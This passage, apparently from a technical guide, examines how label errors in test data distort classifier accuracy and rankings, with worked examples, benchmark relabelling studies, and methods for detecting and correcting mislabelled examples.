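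Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, calls a measure order-preserving if label errors only shrink differences in this way. Accuracy is order-preserving when both classes have the same rate of label errors, but log-loss isn't, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a perfect classifier always gives the true class a probability of 0.999999. If 10% of the labels are wrong, its average log-loss is about 1.4, so it ranks below a classifier that always answers 50/50, which has a log-loss of 0.69.

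A smaller gap is also harder to detect. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 6% of examples and the worse one alone on 3%, a true gap of 3 points. On 200 test examples, the measured gap has a standard error of about 2.1 points, with or without wrong labels. The better classifier scores higher on about 90% of such test sets if the labels are clean and 85% if a tenth are wrong at random. Averaging over 30 splits of a pool of 1,000 examples raises the 85% to 99%, provided both classifiers use the same splits and retraining doesn't change their mistakes.

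If the true gap is only half a point and the classifiers disagree as often as before, the better one leads on 53% of single test sets and in 65% of averages. Averaging still helps, but the pool is too small to show reliably which classifier is better.

### Errors that depend on the true class

Labellers often make more mistakes on one class than on another. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a weaker guarantee that allows for this. They assume that an example's chance of getting each label depends only on its true class, and that the correct label is the most likely one for every class. A perfect classifier then has the highest possible observed accuracy, $1-e$, where $e$ is the share of labels that are wrong.

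A correct answer on an example of class $i$ matches its label with probability $T_{ii}$, while a wrong answer $j$ matches with the smaller probability $T_{ij}$, so every mistake lowers the expected score. With ten classes, even labels that are correct only 30% of the time satisfy the theorem if no wrong label is as common as the right one.

If $\delta$ is the smallest difference $T_{ii} - T_{ij}$ for any pair of classes, each mistake costs at least $\delta$, which gives the bound

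$$1 - A \leq \frac{(1 - e) - O}{\delta}.$$

A classifier whose observed accuracy is near the maximum must be nearly perfect. In the running example, if both classes have 10% wrong labels, $\delta$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. An observed accuracy of 82% is 8 points below the 90% maximum, so the classifier is wrong on at most $8/0.8 = 10$% of examples.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that two mediocre classifiers will be ranked correctly, because mistakes on different classes can lower the measured score by different amounts. For example, suppose a pool contains 500 spam messages and 500 others, and the labeller missed 100 of the spam messages at random but made no other mistakes. The correct label is still the most likely one for both classes. The table compares two spam filters on this pool.

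| Filter | Spam identified | Other messages identified | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 480 of 500 | 420 of 500 | 90% | 80.8% |
| Worse | 400 of 500 | 480 of 500 | 88% | 82.0% |

Each mistake on an ordinary message lowers a filter's agreement with the labels by one point. A mistake on spam lowers it by only 0.6 on average, because a fifth of the spam is mislabeled as ordinary, and a mistake on those messages adds a point instead. The worse filter makes 120 mistakes against the better filter's 100, but most of its mistakes are on spam, so it agrees with the labels more often. Averaging over more random splits would still rank it first.

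We can also use these penalties to tell when the ranking is reliable. Here the largest penalty for a mistake is 1/0.6, or 1.67, times the smallest. If one filter's score falls short of the 90% maximum by more than 1.67 times as much as the other's, that filter must have made more mistakes. The shortfalls in the table are 9.2 and 8.0 points, too close to tell which filter made more mistakes.

Haddad writes in a footnote that the results hold almost unchanged when the two classes have different label error rates. This is true for AUC but not for accuracy, where the spam filters are a counterexample. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random spam message a higher spam score than a random ordinary one. Every AUC comparison involves one message of each kind, so unequal error rates shrink all differences between classifiers' AUCs by the same factor.

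Chen and colleagues conclude that a noisy validation set, meaning held-out data with some wrong labels, is reliable for choosing models. By their second bound, a classifier fixed in advance and scored on 1,000 such examples has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its long-run observed accuracy by more than 4.8 points. For the best of 100 candidates, the same argument gives 6.8 points, which is larger than the differences that usually matter.

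Their experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. They gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels random wrong values and used 5,000 examples from this noisy set to decide which stage of training to keep. The chosen network was right on 90.1% of clean test images, compared with 74.2% for the network at the end of training. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real label errors, choosing the stage with noisy labels gave 69.1% accuracy and choosing it with clean labels gave 69.0%. With a stronger training method, clean labels did better, by 74.7% to 74.2%. Each choice was between stages of the same training run. Choosing between different kinds of classifier is harder if one kind is better at learning the labeller's habitual errors.

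### Errors that favour one classifier

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, a paper mainly about how to spend a labelling budget, give the exact condition for two classes when label errors and classifier errors are related. Examples on which the two classifiers agree add the same amount to both scores, so only the disagreements matter. Let $d_b$ be the share of examples on which only the better classifier is right, and $d_w$ the share on which only the worse one is. The true gap is $d_b - d_w$. If the labels are correct on a share $q_b$ of the first group and $q_w$ of the second, the expected observed gap is

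$$(2q_b - 1)\,d_b - (2q_w - 1)\,d_w,$$

and the better classifier wins on average if and only if

$$2q_b - 1 > (2q_w - 1)\,\frac{d_w}{d_b}.$$

Since $d_w$ is smaller than $d_b$, the condition always holds if the labels are mostly right in both groups and at least as accurate in the group that only the better classifier gets right as in the other. Dorner and Hardt consider this the normal case. In their example, the better classifier fails only on the hardest tenth of the data and the worse one guesses. The examples that only the worse classifier gets right therefore all come from that tenth, where people also make more labelling mistakes.

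The condition can fail if the worse classifier has learned the labeller's mistakes. The earlier classifiers had true accuracies of 90% and 87%. In a pool of 1,000, only the better one is right on 60 examples and only the worse one on 30. If 24 of the 60 have wrong labels that the worse classifier reproduces, and all 30 labels in the other group are correct, then $q_b = 0.6$ and $q_w = 1$. The condition fails because 0.2 is not greater than 0.5. The better classifier matches the labels on 36 of the 90 disagreements and the worse one on 54, so the worse one scores 1.8 points higher.

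A very small number of wrong labels can reverse a ranking. Each one changes the gap between two classifiers by at most two examples, so 14 wrong labels anywhere in the test set cannot erase a true lead of 30 examples, but 16 in the worst places, an error rate of 1.6%, reverse it. The overall error rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a close ranking is correct.

The next table shows how often the better classifier scores higher, for test sets of 200 and for averages over 30 splits of 1,000 examples. The two classifiers disagree on 9% of examples in every row. The last row uses the error rates from the worked case.

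| Labels | Expected gap | Ahead on one split | Ahead in the average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +3.0 points | 90% | over 99% |
| 10% wrong at random | +2.4 points | 85% | 99% |
| 2.4% wrong, all favouring the worse classifier | −1.8 points | 17% | 4% |

When label errors are random, averaging over many splits reveals a real difference between classifiers that a single split might miss. But if systematic errors favor the worse classifier, averaging removes most of the chance variation that would sometimes have put the better one ahead. The builder sees the worse classifier win in split after split and may take that consistency as proof that it is better.

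A builder who suspects this can check the labels of the items on which the classifiers disagree. In the example, that means checking 90 labels instead of 1,000. When there are two classes, only those labels can affect the ranking.

### Rankings before and after correction

In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet classifiers before and after correcting the test labels. The ranking on the whole test set hardly changed. But on the 1,428 mislabeled images for which reviewers had agreed on a new label, correcting the labels moved NASNet, a large network, from first to 29th and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, from last to first.

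"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimates that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected ImageNet test set if the 1,428 mislabeled images made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%. The paper simulates this higher error rate by removing correctly labeled images, which assumes that additional errors would be of the same kind. The way the 1,428 images were selected may also have influenced the result. An algorithm that relied on a ResNet-50 proposed the new labels, and an image was included only if reviewers agreed with the proposal. That gave ResNet-50 an advantage on these images, and perhaps ResNet-18 too, since it has a similar design.

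More recent evidence comes from benchmarks with far more errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, audited ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images that a model called CLIP had misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops. This filter keeps hard images but also mislabeled ones, because a good model's correct answers to those are marked wrong every time. About half the images came from ImageNet, and 32% of those with a settled relabeling had no correct label among those the benchmark accepts.

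Guo ranked 103 classifiers twice, once by the original answers and once by the corrected ones, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's $\tau$. To compute $\tau$, take the share of classifier pairs that both rankings put in the same order and subtract the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| Images | Answers accepted after correction | Kendall's $\tau$ |
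|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard, the part from ImageNet | Original and corrected | 0.95 |
| The same part, images showing an ImageNet class | Corrected only | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-Hard, all images | Original and corrected | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-A, a sample of 600 | Original and corrected | 0.99 |

A value of 0.93 means that about 3.5% of the pairs changed order, and the top ten models in that comparison moved by up to two places. The order was far more stable than the accuracy. Adding corrected answers on the ImageNet part raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. One likely reason is that the 103 models range from AlexNet, an early network, to models trained on billions of images, so most pairs are far apart in accuracy. The 0.99 for ImageNet-A, another set of hard images, is weak evidence because two AI models supplied its corrections, and they had found only one of 14 wrong labels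 that a person identified.

Wrong labels can bias the scores of one family of models even when the overall ranking is stable. Guo tested 22 models trained, like CLIP, to match images with text, and compared their accuracy on ImageNet-Hard with what their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. They scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones. On the images that people had relabeled, the deficit only shrank, from 12.5 to 8.4 points, so the reversal depends on the corrections made by AI models. Guo suggests, but didn't test, that a set filtered with CLIP accumulates wrong labels that lower the scores of models like CLIP.

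Most comparisons also held on RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned pages with about 10.5% of labels wrong. Larson and Leach tested four models with text from two page-reading programs, and all four did better with text from Textract under both the original and the corrected labels. After correction, Textract's advantage fell from 5.88 to 5.75 points for BERT and rose from 4.11 to 4.56 for LayoutLM. If the label errors had been independent, correcting them should have widened every gap by about an eighth, but three of the four narrowed. Among the five retrained models shown earlier for this dataset, only AlexNet and the linear classifier changed places.

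Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for errors in HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot replies in which a person has marked the better one in each pair. They used a language model to pick out 450 suspicious pairs from the 8,552 in the test set, and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed 191 of them as errors. When two more models judged the same pairs, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38.

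The three tested language models disagreed with the human label on 35% to 39% of all pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the 191 confirmed errors. The models therefore often lost marks for choosing what the judge considered the better reply. Part of the higher disagreement comes from how the researchers chose the pairs, because the models also disagreed with 53% to 61% of the suspicious labels that the judge had cleared. The judge may also share preferences with the tested models.

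Better models lost slightly more to label errors. Qwen3.5-27B, which agreed with the labels most often overall, was marked wrong on 83% of the confirmed errors, compared with 73% for Gemma3-12B, which agreed least often. Leaving out the 191 pairs would widen the gap between them from 3.3 points to about 3.6 but would not change the order of the three models.

Song and colleagues also trained the same model on each of four versions of the training data, three of them cleaned in different ways. The four results ranked in the same order on the raw and the repaired test sets, with the best ahead of the worst by 0.51 and 0.59 points respectively. But a second training run on the best version, with a slightly different build of the software, would have placed third on both test sets. So chance differences in training affected this ranking more than the wrong test labels did.

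Label errors changed the ranking of systems on BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compared rankings on a random sample of BIRD's development set before and after correction and found that they correlated only weakly. Before correction, the ranking on the sample closely matched the one on the full development set, so the choice of sample does not explain the change.

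*SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of BIRD's development set is faulty. BIRD's official leaderboard uses a separate, hidden test set. For the top 30 systems, Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings on the two sets was 0.664. If the hidden set were clean and independent, many of the small differences on the development set should have been reversed there, giving an expected $\tau$ of only 0.41. The excess agreement is consistent with both sets containing the same kinds of error, although real differences too small for the development set to establish could also contribute. Random splits of one pool have even more in common than these two sets, so they too can agree on a ranking because they share the same kinds of error.

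## Using repeated splits to find the flawed examples

Averaging discards most of the information that repeated splitting produces. With 30 random 80/20 splits, each example is tested about six times, each time on a classifier that didn't train on it. If the predictions repeatedly differ from the example's label, the label may be wrong.

In the running example, suppose that the label errors are independent and that retraining changes nothing. The classifier then disagrees with 90 of the 100 wrong labels and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Half of these 180 suspects are mislabelled, compared with a tenth of the pool. If the classifier has instead learned the labeller's mistakes, it disagrees with only 45 labels, all of them correct.

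### Filters that vote

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, use several kinds of classifier so that the result doesn't depend on the weaknesses of any one. They split the training data into four parts, train a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier on three of them, and have each predict the labels of the fourth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every example has three held-out predictions. A majority filter discards an example if at least two predictions contradict its label, and a consensus filter discards it only if all three do. The final classifier trains on the remaining examples.

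Suppose there are two classes and three classifiers, each wrong on 10% of examples independently of the others. A majority filter then discards a correct label with probability $3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%$, and a consensus filter does so with probability $(0.1)^3 = 0.1\%$. But the consensus filter keeps a wrong label if even one classifier repeats it, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$, compared with 2.8% for the majority filter.

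Real classifiers tend to fail on the same examples, so the filters are less accurate than this. Brodley and Friedl switched training labels between classes that experts considered easy to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland in a satellite dataset of 3,398 places. With 14% of the labels switched, the nearest-neighbour classifier contradicted 24% of the untouched labels. If three classifiers had that rate and erred independently, all three would contradict the same label in 1.4% of cases, but the consensus filter discarded 7% of the untouched labels. It caught 58% of the switched labels. The majority filter caught 82% but discarded 20% of the untouched ones.

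Filtering still made the nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate. On test examples with untouched labels, its accuracy was 76.5% without a filter, 82.8% with the consensus filter and 85.0% with the majority filter, compared with 87.3% when no labels had been switched. Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data are plentiful and the consensus filter when they are scarce.

### Counting appearances in the worst fold

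*Cross-Validation Is All You Need* (Chen and Martel, 2023) proposes ReCoV, a method that uses only the score of each fold, not the individual predictions. ReCoV repeats K-fold cross-validation thousands of times, shuffling the data each time, and records which examples were in the worst-scoring fold. If label quality had no effect on the scores, an example would be in the worst of five folds a fifth of the time, and its count would follow a binomial distribution. ReCoV therefore flags examples as possibly flawed when their counts are too high to be due to chance.

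In the running example, a fold of 200 contains 36 of the classifier's 180 disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The worst of the five folds contains about 42.3 on average. Each of the 180 examples is therefore in the worst fold with probability $42.3/180 = 23.5\%$, and each of the other 820 with probability $157.7/820 = 19.2\%$.

| Repetitions | Average count if the classifier disagrees with the label | Average count if it agrees | Standard deviation |
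|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 19 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 235 | 192 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 2,350 | 1,923 | 40 |

After 100 repetitions the two groups overlap heavily, and after 10,000 they are clearly separate. But half of the 180 suspects have correct labels, and more repetitions can't separate them from the other half.

Chen and Martel avoided this difficulty in their main test because the task was easy. They used 8,124 mushrooms labeled edible or poisonous, which a logistic regression can classify perfectly when its training labels are right. After switching 10% or 20% of the labels, they ran five-fold cross-validation 50,000 times and found every switched label without a false alarm.

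Liu, Jin and Han (2026), in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, give a related idea a theoretical basis. They draw many random subsets, including each example with probability $q$, and run cross-validation inside each subset. Each example's score is the average error of the subsets that contain it. A mislabeled example adds a wrong label to every subset it is in, so the average share of wrong labels in its subsets is higher than for a correctly labeled example by about

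$$\frac{1-q}{(N-1)q+1},$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool. With 1,000 examples and $q = 0.4$, the difference is only 0.15 percentage points, and the paper's illustration uses two million subsets to make it visible. Liu and colleagues prove that, in large pools with enough subsets, these average shares form two separate groups, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones.

However, the user can't observe the share of wrong labels and must use the cross-validation error instead. The method assumes that this error rises with the share of wrong labels. But a correctly labeled hard example can also raise the error of the subsets that contain it, and wrong labels that the classifier has learned can lower the error. The simulations used randomly switched labels, which suit the assumption. With 10% to 30% of labels switched, the method typically removed 85% to 95% of the wrong ones and kept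 at least 86% of the correct ones.

### Confident learning

A classifier that gives spam a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% cast the same vote in a filter. Confident learning, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2019), uses the probabilities themselves to estimate which classes the labellers confused:

1. Run cross-validation and record the probability $p_j(x)$ that the classifier gives to each class $j$ for each held-out example $x$.
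2. For each class, calculate a threshold $t_j$, the average of $p_j(x)$ over the examples labeled $j$.
3. If an example labeled $i$ has a probability of at least $t_j$ for class $j$, count it as an example of class $j$ with the label $i$. If several classes reach their thresholds, choose the most probable.
4. Put the counts in a table of recorded labels against apparent true classes, and rescale them to match the number of labels of each class in the pool.

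Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for spam and 0.9 for ordinary messages. A message labeled ordinary with a spam probability of 0.85 counts as mislabeled spam. One with a spam probability of 0.7 reaches neither threshold, so it isn't counted, although the classifier would predict spam. The separate thresholds compensate for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others.

The rescaled table estimates how common each confusion is. For ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, which would make a blurred picture of a missile no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one.

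The 2021 survey by Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to choose the labels that crowd workers checked. The workers judged between 15% (MNIST) and 90% (AudioSet) of the flagged labels to be wrong. One false alarm was a correctly labeled picture of an airplane, taken from inside the cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 didn't match well with those that people recognized.

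*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 17 datasets, compared four methods for detecting artificially added label errors. Confident learning came last. The best method, SimiFeat, compares each label with those of similar examples and doesn't need a trained classifier. The comparison may understate how well confident learning works, because the method needs good predicted probabilities, and Goswami and colleagues did little tuning and used some weak classifiers.

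### A panel of language models

Classifiers trained on overlapping parts of one pool are a rather uniform jury. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 language models to 20,986 benchmark questions. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the test takers and the properties of the questions together. The probability that a model of ability $\theta$ gives the recorded answer is

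$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and $c$ is the success rate of very weak models. The ceiling $d$ is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model, which should be close to 1 for a sound question. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flagged it if the second curve fitted better. This happens when stronger models are less likely to give the recorded answer.

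Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% were mislabeled or subjective (no single answer was clearly best), compared with 3% of unflagged questions. Excluding subjective questions, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabeled. The method works less well with few models. Precision for the top 100 fell from 98% with 114 models to 71% with seven.

However, 3% of the roughly 18,000 unflagged questions is about 550, so the flags caught only a little over half of the questionable ones. The verdicts also came from another language model, GPT-5.4, which compared arguments from models on both sides. Leaving GPT-5.4's answers out of the panel hardly changed the ranking, but all the models may make some of the same mistakes.

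GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions written and checked by experts. Six of its 165 questions were flagged, and Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms. Weak models apparently guessed on these questions while strong ones converged on the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong label can produce the same pattern of answers, so Land and Bikel call the flagged list "a review queue and not a relabeling".

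### Hard examples and learned mistakes

All these methods depend on classifiers disagreeing with the labels, so they can flag correct labels on hard examples and tend to miss wrong labels that the classifiers have learned to repeat.

Brodley and Friedl saw an extreme case of the first problem in a dataset of Australian bush fires. The task was to predict from the weather whether a day would have no fire or a fire of one of seven severities. Before they had switched any labels, the majority filter cut the fire days in the training set from 972 to 49. A decision tree trained on the filtered data was still more accurate on the test set, because filtering biased it towards predicting "no fire" and about 70% of the test days had no fire. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the measurements couldn't distinguish the severities or that the labels were too subjective.

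They also warned that cross-validation may not reveal the second problem if the same process labeled all the data. In Goswami and colleagues' experiments, uniformly random errors were easier to detect than errors that depended on the class or the individual example.

A strict rule can miss many real errors, as Guo's audit of the ImageNet validation images shows. The audit compared the labels with the predictions of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's separate training set. All 66 disagreed with the labels of 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a settled relabeling were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of all images. But these mislabeled images account for only about a fifth of the 5,410 wrong labels. For the rest, at least one classifier predicted the recorded label, even though people had not found that class in the picture.

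The table compares the precision of several rules with the share of wrong labels they caught. For the language-model benchmarks, "wrong" includes subjective questions.

| Study | Rule for flagging a label | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodley and Friedl, land cover, 14% switched | Two of three classifiers disagree | 40% | 82% |
| The same data | All three disagree | 57% | 58% |
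| Guo, ImageNet | One classifier disagrees | 28% | 59% |
| The same data | All 66 disagree | 61% | 21% |
| Land and Bikel, language-model benchmarks | Stronger models disagree more | 81% | about 56% |

In both studies that compare two rules, the stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more wrong labels.

### Deleting the suspects and scoring again

Deleting the flagged examples and recalculating the accuracy on the rest removes the classifier's mistakes from its own test. In the running example, deleting the 180 disagreements raises the observed accuracy from 82% to 100%, although the true accuracy is still 90%. Deleting disagreements would raise the score to 100% even if every label in the pool were correct. Replacing the flagged labels with the classifier's predictions would also produce a score of 100%.

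If the classifier has learned the labeller's mistakes, deleting the examples where its prediction differs from the label removes 45 correct labels and leaves all 100 wrong ones. The score rises from 95.5% to 100%, although the classifier's true accuracy on the original set is 85.5%, and the label error rate rises from 10% to 10.5%.

In experiments with cancer patients, Chen and Martel measured the benefit of cleaning in two ways, one risky and one sound. They predicted survival and scored the models by the concordance index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly. In a group of 132 patients, removing three suspects raised the index from 0.646 to 0.686, but they calculated the second figure by cross-validation without those three, so some of the gain may come from an easier test. For a larger group, they first set aside 134 patients, then removed 15 suspects from the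 other 390 and tested on the same 134 before and after the removal. The index rose from 0.578 to 0.635, which is better evidence that the cleaning improved the model.

Liu and colleagues remove examples until the cross-validation error on the remaining data stops falling. That can be a reasonable stopping rule, but the final error does not estimate the classifier's accuracy on new data. In their simulations, they measured that accuracy on separate test sets with clean labels.

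A builder can safely filter the training part of each split if the test part stays unchanged. The score then still measures agreement with the pool's labels, including the wrong ones. Filtering may bring only a small benefit, however. Goswami and colleagues found no significant difference between classifiers trained on uncleaned data and those trained on data cleaned with three of the four methods.

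To correct test labels, someone has to check the flagged examples independently, preferably without seeing the classifier's answer. In the running example with independent errors, checking all 180 suspects would correct 90 labels and confirm the other 90. The classifier would then score 91%, one point too high, because the ten wrong labels it happened to repeat were never flagged. Using another AI model as the checker can leave more wrong labels uncorrected. In a random sample of ImageNet images, the two models that Guo used as judges agreed on only 47% of the wrong labels.

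Checking only the flagged labels shows how many flags were right, but not how many errors the method missed. If the classifier has learned the labeller's mistakes, an independent checker would find all 45 flagged labels correct, and the score would stay at 95.5%. The builder might then conclude that the pool was clean. Checking a random sample of 100 unflagged examples as well would reveal about ten wrong labels.

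## Repeated splits compared with a clean held-out test set

Suppose an expert has time to check 100 labels. The builder could use those examples as a small trusted test set instead of the averaged score, or keep the average and use the checked labels to correct it. The better choice depends mainly on how the pool's bias compares with the chance error of a small sample.

### Break-even sizes

We can compare the two by their average squared error, which is squared bias plus variance. With two classes and independent label errors, an average over many splits is too low by $e(2A-1)$, where $e$ is the label error rate and $A$ the true accuracy. A trusted test set of $n$ examples has no bias if all its labels are right, but its variance is $A(1-A)/n$. If we ignore the pool's own variance for the moment, the two are equally accurate when

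$$n = \frac{A(1-A)}{e^2(2A-1)^2}.$$

In the running example, the break-even size is $0.09/0.08^2 \approx 14$. A test on 14 clean examples has a standard error of 8 points, which is poor, but no number of splits of the flawed pool does better. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the bias is 0.8 points and the break-even size is $0.09/0.008^2 \approx 1{,}400$. Because $e$ is squared, a pool with a tenth as many wrong labels has a break-even size a hundred times larger.

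At low error rates the pool's variance matters too. The last column of the table includes it for a pool of 1,000, assuming that retraining never changes which examples the classifier gets wrong.

| Wrong labels | Bias | Break-even size, pool variance ignored | Break-even size, pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 14 | 14 |
| 5% | 4 points | 56 | 52 |
| 2% | 1.6 points | 352 | 251 |
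| 1% | 0.8 points | 1,406 | 561 |

With 2% of labels wrong, the average over splits is a better estimate than a test on 100 clean examples. These figures assume that the clean examples come from the same source as the classifier's future work, that setting them aside leaves enough training data, and that the classifier's errors are independent of the labeller's. If the classifier has learned the labeller's mistakes, as in the example where it scores 95.5% but has a true accuracy of 85.5%, the bias is 10 points and the break-even size is 12 clean examples.

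### Correcting for a known error rate

A builder who knows $e$ can use the earlier correction, $A = (O-e)/(1-2e)$, which turns 82% into 90%. *Cleaning Crowdsourced Labels Using Oracles for Statistical Classification* (Dolatshah, Teoh and colleagues, 2018) applies an equivalent correction to each example. It scores an agreement with the recorded label as $(1-e)/(1-2e)$ instead of the usual 1, and a disagreement as $-e/(1-2e)$ instead of 0. When $e$ is 10%, these scores are 1.125 and −0.125. In the running example, the classifier agrees with 820 labels and disagrees with 180, so its total is $820 \times 1.125 - 180 \times 0.125 = 900$ out of 1,000.

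The correction removes the bias but magnifies the chance variation. By their variance formula, a single noisy label has a variance of

$$A(1-A) + \frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2} = 0.09 + 0.141 = 0.231,$$

compared with 0.09 for a clean label. It therefore takes about 2.6 noisy labels to provide as much information as one clean label, and the pool of 1,000 is worth about 390 clean examples. The price is 1.1 noisy labels if 1% are wrong and 5.9 if 20% are.

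Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, asked how many noisy test examples are worth one clean one. They assumed, as the calculation above does, that the labeller's error rate is known and that the labeller and the classifier are statistically independent. They found that the number can be "surprisingly low" for realistic error rates, but it also depends on the classifier. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 99%, each clean label is worth about 15 noisy ones when 10% are wrong, because a clean test of such a classifier has very little variance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds a similar pattern when language models grade answers. It shows that corrected machine grades have their greatest advantage over human grades alone when about half the answers are right.

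Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds for cases where the labeller and the classifier are not independent. More simply, the distortion can't exceed $e$, so the true accuracy must be within $e$ of the observed accuracy. If 10% of labels are wrong, an observed accuracy of 82% means a true accuracy between 72% and 92%, and 95.5% means one between 85.5% and 100%. The classifier that has learned the labeller's mistakes has a true accuracy of 85.5%, the bottom of the second range.

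Near the values in the running example, each point of error in $e$ changes the corrected accuracy by about one point. If the builder estimates $e$ by checking 100 randomly chosen labels, the standard error is 3 points, which adds about as much uncertainty to the corrected accuracy. But scoring the classifier directly on those 100 checked examples also gives an estimate with a standard error of 3 points, and doesn't require independence. At this error rate, the correction is useful only if $e$ comes from elsewhere, such as a larger study of the same labellers.

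Dolatshah and colleagues describe two common ways to estimate labellers' error rates. The builder can hide examples with known answers among the others, or have several people label the same examples and compare their answers. If two labellers err independently on 10% of examples each, they disagree on 18%, and the builder can calculate the 10% error rate from that figure. Mistakes that both labellers make for the same reason don't show up as disagreements, so this estimate can be too low.

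### Error rates that depend on the classifier

A more general correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses two rates instead of one. Let $q_1$ be the share of the classifier's correct answers that match the recorded label, and $q_0$ the share of its wrong answers that don't. Then

$$A = \frac{O + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With independent errors, both rates are 0.9 in the running example, and the formula again gives 90%. If the classifier has learned the labeller's mistakes, all its correct answers match the labels, so $q_1 = 1$, but only 45 of its 145 wrong answers differ from the labels, so $q_0 = 0.31$. The formula then gives the true accuracy, 85.5%, which the correction with a single error rate could not.

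The rates therefore have to be measured for the classifier being evaluated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that several models can in principle share the same rates, provided the judge's error rates don't vary between them. A classifier that has learned the labeller's habits violates that condition. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. In the learned-mistakes case the denominator is 0.31, so the correction more than triples any sampling error in the observed accuracy.

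The rates are usually estimates, so a confidence interval should allow for their uncertainty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied the correction to results from 65,704 pairs, drawing new values for both rates in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions. Their intervals include the uncertainty from the small calibration set, but assume that the rates are the same across all the pairs.

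That assumption is risky when the checked examples were chosen because they were easy to obtain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that a convenience sample can give the wrong correction if labelling errors are more common on, for instance, high-risk content that many people see. Random sampling avoids this problem.

### Relabelling a random part of the pool

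The builder can also correct the score without estimating any error rates:

1. Run the repeated splits and record the held-out predictions.
2. Draw a random sample of examples and have an expert relabel them without seeing the old labels or the predictions.
3. For each sampled example, subtract the classifier's score on the old label from its score on the new one.
4. Add the average difference to the score for the whole pool.

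With two classes, the difference is +1 if the classifier was right and the old label wrong, −1 if both were wrong, and 0 if the old label was right. If several splits tested the same example, the builder averages that example's scores. The training labels must stay as they were, because changing them would produce a different classifier.

In the running example, relabelling all 1,000 examples would give 90 differences of +1 and 10 of −1. The average difference over all 1,000 examples is 0.08, which raises the score from 82% to 90%. If the classifier has learned the labeller's mistakes, there are 100 differences of −1, which lower the score from 95.5% to 85.5%. Relabelling a random sample gives the same corrections on average, so the builder needn't know whether the errors follow a pattern.

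This is a form of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. Here the recorded labels supply the cheap measurements. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are biased. How many clean labels it saves depends on the variance of the difference $D$. For independent errors and two classes, this is

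$$\text{Var}(D) = e - e^2(2A-1)^2.$$

At a 10% error rate the variance is 0.094, slightly more than the 0.09 from clean labels alone, so the pool doesn't help. At 2% the variance is 0.020, and the same precision needs about 4.5 times fewer clean labels if the pool is very large. With a pool of 1,000, relabelling 100 examples at a 2% error rate gives the same precision as about 340 clean labels alone.

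Giving the pool less weight makes the method more efficient. Let $\hat{A}_c$ be the accuracy on the clean labels, $\hat{O}_c$ the accuracy on the old labels of the same examples, and $\hat{O}$ the observed accuracy on the whole pool. The weighted estimate is

$$\hat{A}_c + \lambda(\hat{O} - \hat{O}_c).$$

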